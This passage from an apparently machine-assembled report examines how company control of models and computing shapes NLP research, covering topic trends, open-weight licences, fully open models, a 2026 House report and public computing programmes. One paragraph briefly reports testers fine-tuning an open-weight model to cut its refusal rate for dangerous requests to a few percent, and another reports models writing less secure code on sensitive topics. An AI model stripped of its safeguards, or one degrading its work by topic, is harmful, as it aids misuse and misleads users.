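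Aitken and colleagues compared the work of academics and companies more directly by sorting the 100 EMNLP 2022 papers they studied by type. A paper could belong to more than one type. The table leaves out six papers that had authors from nonprofit organisations but none from companies.

| Type of paper | Academic (50 papers) | At least one company author (44 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and analysis | 11 | 5 |
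| New dataset | 10 | 16 |
| New pre-trained model | 2 | 5 |
| New way of measuring results | 1 | 5 |
| Best result so far on a test | 18 | 16 |
| Best result on a restricted version of a test | 18 | 17 |
| Ethics | 2 | 1 |

Interpretability and analysis papers examine an existing model or method to learn more about it, which usually takes little computing power. They made up 22% of the academic papers and 11% of those with a company author. A difference in this direction would be expected if scarce computing power pushed academics toward work that needs less of it, but this one is too small to rule out chance. If both groups had written such papers at the same rate, academics would have produced eight or nine of the 16, two or three fewer than they did.

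The difference is in the same direction when papers are classed by where most of their authors work (14 of 72 academic papers and 2 of 23 company papers). With only two company papers, this is even weaker evidence. The two groups also claimed record results at almost the same rate, though academics would have had good reason to stop trying for records if money decided who set them.

### The growth of expensive topics

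If a shortage of GPUs determined what the whole field studied, topics that need little computing power should have become more common. Chen and colleagues found that papers on syntax, sentiment analysis and discourse generally reported modest hardware, while papers on language modelling, code models and agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks) reported more powerful machines.

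Research has shifted toward topics that are expensive to study. *Drift Inspector* (2026) describes a system for tracking claims in scientific papers and applies it to 748 EMNLP papers from each year between 2020 and 2025. The share for parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammatical structure, fell by 97%. The shares for translation, dialogue and question answering each fell by about four percentage points. The share for agents grew more than tenfold, and the share for models that combine language and images tripled.

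A shortage of computing power cannot explain why researchers would abandon parsing, one of the NLP subjects that need the least of it. A better explanation is that new models attracted them. Someone who could never train a model capable of acting as an agent can still build an agent by calling an API, without a GPU. Chen and colleagues' figures cover only papers that report GPUs, so they leave out work done only through APIs.

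This attraction could still amount to capture, because the models that attract researchers mostly come from companies. But the mechanism differs from the one Strubell and colleagues described. They feared that researchers would be unable to follow the latest work, whereas many have followed it closely.

The percentages may also overstate the decline of older topics. Claims about parsing still appear, scattered across EMNLP papers on other subjects. Some researchers have also moved to other conferences. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), the main NLP venues published about 80% of active NLP researchers' papers until 2020 and 63% in 2025, while the share at general machine-learning venues rose from about 4% to 31%. If the researchers who moved study different topics from those who stayed, the balance of topics at EMNLP will change even if nobody changes subject.

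### Whether companies benefit from the pattern

Companies hold a growing share of the resources and output of AI research. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, the same amount that Google spent on its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Aitken and colleagues cite an estimate that industry's share of large AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

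Company research also attracts more attention per paper. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared corporate and academic papers on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025. The 1,527 corporate papers averaged 78 citations each, and the 3,578 academic papers averaged 22. This attention gives companies an opportunity to influence which questions others study, but a paper may be heavily cited simply because it describes a useful model.

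Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, argued in 2021 that companies' investments in joint research have captured academics and skewed their agendas, according to *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020). She compared the companies' methods with the US military's earlier influence on science.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) recounts that Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla saw strong similarities between tobacco companies' influence on public-health research and technology companies' influence on AI research. They asked readers to imagine a health conference with tobacco money behind many of the speakers and much of the event. Gnewuch and Ruas cite the Abdallas' finding that 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company.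 Mohamed Abdalla also worked on *The Elephant in the Room* and the EMNLP survey by Aitken and colleagues.

The comparison with tobacco research is a good reason to disclose funding, because a financial tie can affect judgement in any field. It is weaker evidence about which topics NLP researchers study. Tobacco companies had one central fact to hide, that smoking kills, and every study confirming it threatened their whole business. An AI company often gains from learning where its model fails, because it can then fix the fault. The 59% figure also describes authors' finances, not what they wrote.

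The best-known dispute over an unwelcome paper involved a company's own employees. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others wrote about the risks of large language models and argued that the focus on these models draws effort away from research that needs fewer resources. Google opposed publication, and Klinger and colleagues report that this eventually led to the dismissal of Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of its leading ethics researchers. Google described Gebru's departure as a resignation. Besiroglu and colleagues see the case as a reason to value tenured academics, whom a company cannot dismiss. But a supplier has less power over a university than an employer has over its staff, so the case is poor evidence of what happens to academics.

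### Measuring how narrow the field has become

Klinger and colleagues tested the claim that AI research has narrowed. They collected 1.84 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) dated up to August 2020 and selected the ones about AI. A program then sorted the words in those papers' abstracts into several hundred topics.

A field is more diverse if it spreads its papers evenly across topics, and if those topics differ more from each other. The Rao-Stirling index, one of three measures they used, combines both:

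D = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is topic i's share of the research and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, which is larger when the two rarely appear in the same paper. If a field has only two topics, at a distance of 0.8, and each has half the papers, the index is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. If one topic grows to 90% of the papers, the index falls to 0.14. An even split between two similar topics, at a distance of 0.2, gives an index of only 0.10.

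On this index, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. A simpler measure of how evenly papers were spread showed much the same pattern. The third measure, which counted only the distances between topics, levelled off earlier. Several checks, including a different method of finding topics, gave broadly similar results.

Klinger and colleagues then compared papers that involved companies with the rest, using random samples of 1,000 papers from each group. The company samples were less diverse on every measure. Companies worked more on language, computer vision, advertising, recommendation systems and software for GPUs, while academics did relatively more on medicine, law and ethics. The company topics fit the companies' businesses well, as one would expect of research that companies pay their own staff to do.

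The difference was less clear between individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations that had each published at least 75 AI papers, adjusting for how much they published. Companies were narrower in 15 of the 18 versions of this analysis, but in only five was the difference too large to attribute easily to chance. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford, although the estimates for single organisations were very uncertain.

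The narrow range of topics studied at these universities has two plausible explanations. The universities have close ties to companies and may have adopted those companies' interests. They also compete with one another for the same students, prizes and prestige, which would lead them to the same topics even without company influence.

In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared academic, company and joint teams over 25 years of AI research. All-academic teams tended to produce more novel papers, and company teams were several times more likely to produce record-setting models. Joint teams had the most impact, but their papers were less novel than those of academic teams. The results held after adjusting for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige. Working with a company may make academics more conventional,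 or academics may look for company partners mainly when they have a conventional project that needs large machines.

Funding seems to make little difference to the range of fields that AI researchers cite. Gnewuch and Ruas looked at which academic fields papers at leading AI conferences cited. The ten most-cited fields received 77% of citations from company-funded papers, 75% from papers with public or nonprofit funding and 72% from papers without funding. Each group cited its own papers more than the other groups did, and this preference was weakest among company-funded papers. The fields are as broad as linguistics and mathematics, so the figures could miss a change of topic within NLP.

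### Other reasons research changes direction

A shortage of computing power can lead to good research. A team that cannot train a larger model may find out why a small one fails, or how to train it with less computing power, as Khandelwal and colleagues did with Pythia-1B. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the same effect among Chinese developers, who responded to limits on chip exports by making their methods more efficient. Most of those developers were not academics, but their response shows that hardware shortages can prompt new research as well as prevent it. Gnewuch and Ruas found that papers with public or nonprofit funding drew more on theory than others did.

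Company models have made some questions easier to answer. Before 2020, no university had a model of GPT-3's size to test. Chen and colleagues, who studied whether expensive hardware leads to more scientific influence, needed the type and number of GPUs used in almost 14,000 papers, which would have taken people months to read. They labelled 400 papers by hand to check the method, then had a DeepSeek model extract the details from the rest. The model scored 0.88 out of 1 for getting both type and number right. Their study has no obvious value to the companies that sell hardware.

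Company money can also widen researchers' choice of topics. Aitken and colleagues cite research which found that university professors with industry funding published more, and that the money let them examine more novel and interesting topics. That research appeared in 2005 and did not concern NLP, so it suggests only that this can happen.

Governments remain the most frequently named funders of AI research. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data for 2018 to 2022, public and nonprofit organisations supported 51% of papers and large technology companies 10%. If funders shape topics, governments have had more opportunities to do so than companies. Companies can still influence research they don't fund, because a publicly funded project may run entirely on their models.

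Research topics also change quickly with fashion. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, took topic labels from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences. At the ACL's main conference, the label "large language models" applied to five papers in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The number of papers on neural machine translation stayed roughly flat over those years while the conference almost tripled in size, so translation's share fell by more than half.

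Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, increased just as abruptly, from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025 across the five conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban trace the rise to a 2020 paper from the University of California, Berkeley. A university's idea can therefore lead to the same kind of surge as a company's product. Khanbayov and Kurban do not try to establish what causes such surges.

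Klinger and colleagues review a further explanation from economics. A method becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because they share code, data and skills. Each researcher then does better by joining the majority, even if the field would benefit from continuing to study alternatives. Once a method is popular, this can happen without any company's involvement. Deep learning took off partly because GPUs, which companies had developed for video games, happened to suit it.

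Reviewers add to the pressure when they ask for record scores or closed baselines. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis believe that NLP is on the verge of a corporate takeover, and they put much of the blame on researchers' love of "tables with numbers". They counted the experimental results in the tables of each year's 50 most-cited papers and found a marked rise over a decade, with most of the recent papers having between 100 and 300. They think that leaving this competition for a niche subject damages a researcher's career, so even people who dislike the competition stay in it. They also hoped to measure whether topics had narrowed, but did not complete that analysis.

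### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe what NLP would be like without companies' presence, so Aitken and colleagues suggest two substitutes. Researchers could compare periods when companies had a small presence in the field with periods when they had a large one, or compare subfields where their presence differs today.

The simplest version of the capture argument does not fit the timing that Klinger and colleagues found. Topic diversity stopped growing in 2017, a year before Google released BERT and three years before OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, so dependence on those models cannot have caused the change. An earlier form of dependence might have, since companies already had more computing power and influence by then. The study's data also cover all of AI, and NLP may have followed a different course.

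Comparisons between subfields have a different weakness, which is that companies and academics both enter subjects that look promising. If both groups move from parsing to agents in the same year, the academics may have followed the companies, or both may have noticed that newer models could handle many tasks without a separate parser. *Compute Divide* compares subfields in this way and cannot distinguish between these explanations.

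If a public laboratory had built GPT-3 in 2020 and given the weights to every university, researchers would probably still have rushed to study it, because it could do things no earlier model could. They would have had less reason to study how to word prompts, since they could have fine-tuned the model or examined its internal workings instead. This suggests that company control affected researchers' methods more than their broad subject. That is a judgement about an imaginary case, and someone who thinks a public laboratory would never have built such a model will reach a different conclusion.

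A public supplier of computing power and models would also have had its own interests. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) criticises Genesis, a US government programme for AI-driven science, for reflecting the priorities of an administration that had downgraded climate research. It argues that questions outside such a programme become harder to pursue even if nobody forbids them, because work on them is slower, less visible and harder to fund. The relevant comparison for dependence on companies is therefore dependence on another supplier, rather than a field free of outside influence.

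Better evidence would come from studying researchers' decisions as they make them. A funding agency could ask applicants which project they would propose if computing power were free, then compare the answers with their actual proposals to see what cost had ruled out. To learn whether the projects proposed instead suited the companies that supply computing power, the agency would also have to judge who benefits from each project, and people would often disagree about that.

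### A study of Wolof

Suppose a linguist in Dakar wants to know whether a language model can learn how Wolof speakers emphasise part of a sentence. Wolof, the most widely spoken language in Senegal, marks this emphasis with grammar. "Maa lekk ceeb" means "I am the one who ate rice", and "ceeb laa lekk" means "rice is what I ate". English speakers often make the same distinction by stressing a word.

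The linguist must first choose a model. She wants to compare the probabilities that a model assigns to a suitable and an unsuitable form in the same context, so she can't use a closed model that doesn't provide them. She could download an open-weight model trained on some Wolof, but its maker may not disclose how much, or whether the training text included her test sentences. The model may also split Wolof words into pieces that cut across the grammatical markers she wants to study, because its maker chose the pieces to suit languages with far more text.

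She could avoid these problems by training her own model, and she could afford to do so. Suppose she has collected 20 million words of Wolof, or about 40 million tokens. Training a 100-million-parameter model on ten passes through this text would take 6 × 10⁸ × 4 × 10⁸, or 2.4 × 10¹⁷, operations. Four A100s could do that in about eight minutes, and one RTX 3090 in two or three hours. Collecting and checking the text would be harder than training the model. The model would be much worse than a large one at most tasks, and a reviewer might ask why she had not tested GPT or Gemini.

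It would be easier for her to study a different question with the available tests. She could publish a score for translation between English and Wolof, which other researchers could compare with their own. But the English sentence "I ate rice" does not show which part to emphasise, so several Wolof translations could be correct, and the test might accept only one. A system could therefore score well without handling emphasis correctly. If she used a closed model to write more Wolof examples, that model's mistakes would become part of her data.

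The company would learn from the translation study, for free, how well its model performs in Wolof. It would gain little from a small model built to study grammar. The translation study is therefore both the researcher's easiest option and the one that suits the company best, although nobody there has asked her for anything.

She can still study her original question by asking speakers to judge sentences, training the small model and writing her own test. The large models also give her options that few Wolof researchers had before, such as getting a rough first translation of her recordings to correct. Without them, she might have had no language technology for Wolof.

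Under-resourced languages are neglected for several reasons. Besiroglu and colleagues list them among the subjects that companies have little financial reason to pursue. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis point out that most benchmarks cover only a tiny part of the world's population, and that researchers who move abroad to leading universities usually end up working on something other than their own language. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the weaknesses of large language models, found that among ACL papers on these weaknesses, the share about language and culture fell from about 20% in the second quarter of 2023 to 12% at the end of 2024, but the decline was not statistically significant.

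## Whether downloadable models remove the dependence

Independence here means being able to run, keep, inspect, alter and rebuild a model without anyone's permission. Downloading an open-weight model gives a researcher only part of this. A linguist in Dakar could keep the model and read its output probabilities, but she could not find out how much Wolof was in its training data.

These five abilities extend the older idea of open-source software, which anyone can use, study, modify and share. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a standard that applies this idea to AI. According to Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), the standard requires developers to release the code, the parameters and information about the data. Developers can describe the data instead of releasing it, so a model may meet the standard even if nobody else could rebuild it.

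| Without permission, can a researcher... | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| run it? | No | Yes, within the licence | Yes |
| keep it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| inspect it? | No, only its output | Partly: the weights but not the training text | Yes |
| alter it? | No, only through the company's own fine-tuning service | Yes, within the licence | Yes |
| rebuild it? | No | No | Yes, if the data are still available |

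The scores cover permission, not means. Anyone may rebuild a fully open model, but few people have the machines to do it.

### What a downloaded copy secures

A company cannot retire, block or secretly change a downloaded model on a university's disk. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, calls researchers' own copies a critical safeguard and gives the end of Codex as an example of what happens without them. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to store a copy they could share with others, if the licence allows.

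Licences differ on when a company can end a user's right to a downloaded model. Alibaba has released most of its open-weight Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that Alibaba cannot revoke for users who follow its terms. Meta's Llama licences let the company end the agreement with anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the model. Meta could not delete a university's copy itself, but the university's lawyers would probably insist on deletion.

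A local copy also gives access to the model's internal states, the numbers it computes between reading a text and choosing the next word. Someone studying grammar can record these numbers for thousands of sentences and check whether they differ between singular and plural subjects. The researcher can then change the numbers and see whether the model picks a different verb form. If it does, the model was using that information, which the researcher could not have learned from its output alone.

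Fine-tuning a local copy needs no approval either. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), testers took the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu and cut its refusal rate for dangerous requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. Researchers studying how safeguards fail need this freedom to modify a model, which no outsider has with Claude Fable 5. Criminals can use it just as easily, which is the main argument against releasing the weights of very capable models.

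### What the files leave out

Researchers cannot tell from a downloaded model's weights what text it was trained on. This matters to psychologists and linguists who use language models to measure how much of human behaviour word statistics can explain. If people respond to a sentence in a way the model cannot predict, something beyond those statistics may be influencing them. But if the test sentences were in the training text, the model may predict the responses too well. Researchers would then miss a real effect, as *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* warns.

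A downloaded model also retains its maker's choices. Bot Mutiny reports that independent researchers found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A team that uses such a model to label political posts could get biased labels even when it runs the model on its own machine. American models also reflect their makers' preferences, and a team can check either kind for bias by comparing a sample of its labels with human labels.

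Large models need more hardware than most laboratories have. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of GPU memory in a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

Companies host downloadable models for customers who lack the machines to run them, but these customers still depend on a company's service. The dependence is weaker than with GPT, because several companies can offer the same weights. If one of them drops the model or raises its price, the researcher can move to another. But the new host may use different software or settings, which can prevent an exact rerun, as *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* points out.

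### Results from models with 8 billion parameters

Researchers mostly use small open-weight models. Among the mentions of these models for which Dong and colleagues could establish a size, 44% were of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The median was 8 billion, and a few very large models raised the mean to 24.9 billion. Of all open-weight mentions, 19% gave no parameter count, so readers of those papers may not know what size of model the results describe.

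Whether these results hold for larger models depends partly on how researchers measure performance. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model would give no warning of such a jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring.

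Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

Accuracy on single tokens rises by 18 percentage points, while the score on whole answers rises by 71. A team that measured only whole answers might conclude that small models lack the ability, when they already have much of it. With open weights, the team could measure the probability of each token and would see a gradual improvement, which it could try to extrapolate to larger models.

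*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2023) describes tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one, the model had to end a famous saying with an unusual word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending instead.

Findings about how models work sometimes carry over to other models better than scores do. Researchers at Anthropic first worked out how components called induction heads operate in very small models. When a sequence repeats, these components continue it by copying what followed it the last time. The researchers later found components that behave the same way in models with billions of parameters, although they had weaker evidence about what the components contribute in those larger models.

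A comparison of two training methods is riskier to generalise. One method may help an 8-billion-parameter model because it adds an ability that a 70-billion-parameter model already has. The least demanding check is to repeat the experiment on several sizes from one family. Qwen3, for example, comes in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, excluding the versions that use only part of the network for each token. If the benefit shrinks with each increase in size, the team should not expect it in GPT-6.

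Parameter counts are also a poor way to compare models from different generations. Meta reported in 2024 that the chat version of Llama 3 8B solved 62% of the problems in a common programming test, while Llama 2 70B solved 26%. The small models that academics use today can therefore be more capable than the large ones of a few years ago. But the best closed models have improved too, so a study of an 8-billion-parameter model remains weak evidence about them.

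### Who decides on the next release

Downloading a model does not give a researcher the right to its successor. Meta and Alibaba supply most of the open-weight models in NLP papers, and their policies have diverged.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights. It said it hoped to open later versions. Researchers who built their work on Llama still have the files, but they can't be sure that Meta will release more.

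Alibaba still publishes new Qwen models in sizes that a laboratory can run, such as Qwen3.8-27B, but it keeps closed its Max models, which are usually the most capable. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. Those derivatives would still exist if Alibaba stopped publishing, but their makers would have to choose a new starting point for the next ones.

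Most licence terms have little effect on universities. Meta, for example, requires a separate agreement only from companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when it released the model. But two of Meta's conditions have affected researchers. Until July 2024, Llama licences banned using a model's output to improve other language models, which ruled out one common way of making training data. The terms for Llama 4, which handles both images and text, grant no rights to people who live in the European Union, except as users of someone else's product. A doctoral student in Berlin therefore has less right to study Llama 4 than one in Zurich, though both can find the files online.

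Chinese developers may also start to release models less freely. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes it as uncertain whether their ways of earning money from free models will work in the long run. Releases could stop for political reasons too. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models.

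Open-weight models may also owe part of their quality to closed ones. US agencies assessed in September 2026 that six leading Chinese developers had run large distillation campaigns against American models, Bot Mutiny reports. The developers' own research matters too, and the assessment does not show how much of their progress came from distillation. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation in October. If such defences work, the next generation of open-weight models could fall further behind closed ones.

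Estimates of the current lag vary with what they compare. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Mahmood estimated that China's most advanced models were about seven months behind America's, a figure that compares countries and includes closed Chinese models. The House committee describes Zhipu's open-weight model of September 2026 as comparable in cybersecurity to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from five months earlier.

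For most research, a lag of three to seven months matters little. The average project in the survey by Hao and colleagues took more than five months, so even a team that starts with the best closed model may finish after newer models have surpassed it. The lag matters much more to people who need to know what the newest systems can do, such as those who test them for dangerous abilities.

### The House report on Chinese models

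On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen compare these models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid to remove it.

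The report warns that Chinese models are hard to trace, because anyone can download one, adapt it and give it a new name. Anysphere built Cursor's main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an outside developer recognised it. Researchers face the same problem when they compare two models they believe are independent. If both were built on Qwen, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

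The most restrictive of the report's 12 recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee also wants them removed from federal systems. Bot Mutiny reports that the proposal includes a narrow waiver process. Other recommendations call for an American open-weight initiative and a standard for documenting where models come from.

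These proposals would not affect most university research. American academics mostly receive federal money as grants, which are legally different from contracts. A student who studies Qwen on a university cluster with a National Science Foundation grant would not be doing federal contract work. A laboratory with a defence contract would probably have to stop using Qwen for that contract, and researchers who work on computers owned by a government agency might have to stop using it too.

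Restrictions on AI in federal contracts might also come to cover grants, as the Huawei restrictions do. Since August 2020, federal rules have barred grant recipients from spending grant money on Huawei equipment. A similar rule for AI would clearly cover payments to Alibaba's cloud service. Unless Congress banned use as well as spending, the rule might not cover a free download, because the researcher buys nothing.

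The proposals are not law, and Zhou reported in October that Washington was restricting government purchases rather than planning a general ban. That month, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their IT systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

If a ban reached universities, the disruption would depend on how researchers used the models. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months. A laboratory could switch its labelling from Qwen to Gemma in days, but it could not continue a study of Qwen's internal workings on another model or rerun its earlier Qwen experiments. American substitutes would often be weaker, since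 the best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones.

An American open-weight initiative might help universities more than the restrictions would hurt them. It would give them another supplier of models, and if it also published its training data, they could study questions they can't study with Llama or Qwen.

### Four models that outsiders can rebuild

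Fully open models are the hardest test of independence because someone has to pay for all the pre-training and then release everything for free. The table shows who did this for four of the best-known models.

| Model | Who paid | Machines used for training |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | French public bodies gave the computing time, and participants' employers paid for most of the work | Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer |
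| Pythia (2023) | The company Stability AI gave the computing time to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group | Stability AI's cluster |
| OLMo (since 2024) | The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, with donated computing time | LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland, and a cluster from the company Databricks; Google's cloud for some later versions |
| Apertus (2025) | Swiss public institutions | Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer |

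BLOOM came from BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers that the company Hugging Face organised. The model has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, and covers 46 human languages. Training took about three and a half months on 384 A100 GPUs and used computing time worth an estimated €3 million. BLOOM's makers found that it performed about as well as the original GPT-3 on English tests but worse than newer models, including Meta's OPT.

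Because the BLOOM team controlled the whole process, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat could measure the model's carbon emissions instead of guessing them from outside. They estimated 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the electricity used in training, and about 50 tonnes when they included hardware manufacturing and idle power use. However, BLOOM is not fully open, because its licence bans certain harmful uses and its makers restricted access to parts of the training text.

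EleutherAI designed Pythia for research rather than for high scores. It trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, and published 154 saved versions of each from different points in training. Researchers can therefore see when a model learned something and what text it had just been trained on. The team also ran an experiment that nobody outside Meta could run on Llama. They replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last part of the training text, repeated that part of the training, and found less gender bias in the resulting model.

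Others have since retrained the smaller Pythia models, those with up to 410 million parameters. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs from different random starting points. Most runs followed a similar course, but a few went badly wrong, which a single run could not have shown. When Pythia was released, it performed about as well as OPT and BLOOM models of similar size. New models of its size now perform far better, but that matters little for studying how training works.

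A model can also become harder to rebuild over time, as Pythia has. Its training text, a collection called the Pile, included a large set of pirated books. In 2023, the site that hosted the books removed them after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Anyone who wants to repeat the original training exactly now needs a copy that may be illegal to share.

The Allen Institute, started by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, has done more than the others to keep up with commercial models. Its first OLMo model, with 7 billion parameters, performed roughly as well as Llama 2 7B, which was then seven months old. In November 2025, the institute reported that its 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B on reasoning tests after training on about a sixth as much text. Both models were far behind the best closed models.

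Researchers have used OLMo to find things its owners might not have looked for. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo to follow instructions. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens then did more than 2% worse on several tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Outside researchers cannot make this comparison when a company publishes only its final model.

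But OLMo still relied on companies. To prepare OLMo 2 for use as a chatbot, the institute had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which of several answers was best. The institute published these judgements, so others can repeat the training without GPT-4o. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation promised the institute $75 million for further open models, and NVIDIA promised $77 million. NVIDIA, the institute's biggest corporate backer, also makes the chips used to train such models.

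Apertus comes closest to being a public model on a commercial scale. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, excluding websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. They also designed the training to stop the model from memorising long passages. Others can use Apertus to study whether a developer can respect opt-outs and still build a good model.

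Before fine-tuning, the larger Apertus model did about as well as Llama 3.1 70B on general language tests, but its chat version was clearly weaker than Llama and Qwen at mathematics and programming. By the usual formula, training the model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly nine times as many as Llama 3 8B. The laboratory with four A100s has permission to rebuild Apertus, but doing so would take 400 years, compared with about a month for Pythia-1B.

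### Whether openness changes who has power

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) accept that the most open systems let outsiders examine, reuse and extend them. But they argue that openness alone does not bring democratic access or real competition, because a few companies still control the computing power, the data, the hired labour that prepares it, and the main software.

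Widder and colleagues also think that companies can strengthen their position by giving models away. When thousands of outsiders learn Meta's tools and improve its models, Meta can put the improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its systems. Companies can also point to openness when they ask governments for lighter regulation.

The history of the four models partly supports them. All four ran on chips from NVIDIA or AMD, and two depended on computing time from companies. Marin, a newer project that publishes its data, procedures and weights, trained its models on Google's TPUs. Meta's change of course also shows that outsiders have little influence over future releases, no matter how many of them use the existing models.

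Downloadable models can meet the needs of some research even if they don't reduce companies' power over the AI market. A linguist studying how a model represents plural nouns needs a fixed model, its internal states and perhaps its training text. All three are available for Pythia, which she can run on hardware her university owns. Meta could keep all its future models closed without affecting her experiment.

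Company control makes a large difference to anyone who needs current models, because a company decides when the next Llama or Qwen appears, how large it is and what its licence allows. Users who dislike the decision can only stay with the old version or switch to another supplier. Widder and colleagues are right about this kind of power. Dong and colleagues cite them for the narrower point that open-weight models can be used but not scrutinised. Researchers cannot scrutinise the training text, but they can examine every weight, so the claim is too strong for the model itself.

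Fully open models reduce the suppliers' power only as long as someone keeps making new ones. Newer models soon outperformed BLOOM, and BigScience did not follow it with another model of the same size. A public replacement for Llama would have to be retrained every year or two, each time with more computing power than most universities are likely to own.

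## Whether public computers can replace company ones

Governments own computers that could retrain a model like Llama every year or two, and academics can already use them for free. Whether these machines can replace company ones depends on how much time NLP researchers can get on them and how much the public programmes rely on companies.

### From a three-page request to a running job

A researcher with an account and a card number can often start renting GPUs from a cloud company the same day. Getting time on a public machine takes longer. Applicants to the main American programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), must submit a request of up to three pages describing the project's goal, the computing it needs and the team's experience.

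*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) describes what happens after researchers submit a request. At least two reviewers assess each request, in rounds held about once a month. A committee then assigns the successful projects to machines, and may grant less than they requested or choose a different machine. Setting up access takes another one to three weeks, and researchers have 12 months to use their allocation. On most shared machines, each job also waits in a queue behind other people's.

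According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, reviewers typically decide on requests received by the 15th of one month by the end of the next. A team that applied on 15 January could therefore expect to start in March, but one that applied a day later might have to wait until April. For short trials, NAIRR also offers start-up allocations of up to three months on one machine, and it reviews these requests within two weeks.

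Awards of public computing time can be large. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes a sample request for 50,000 GPU-hours, based on a team's earlier finding that one training run took about 500 hours on an A100. Renting that much A100 time at Massed Compute's October 2026 price would cost about $67,500.

An allocation covers computing but not salaries, so applicants need separate funding for the research itself. They must work at an eligible organisation in the United States and make their results public. Cloud customers don't have to meet either condition, but they pay for every hour they use.

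Gil and Jha report that participants in their workshop wanted reviewers to approve a broad research theme, or a laboratory for a longer period, instead of each project. Applying to use a new system and learning it also take proportionally more effort for a small project.

### When owning costs less than renting

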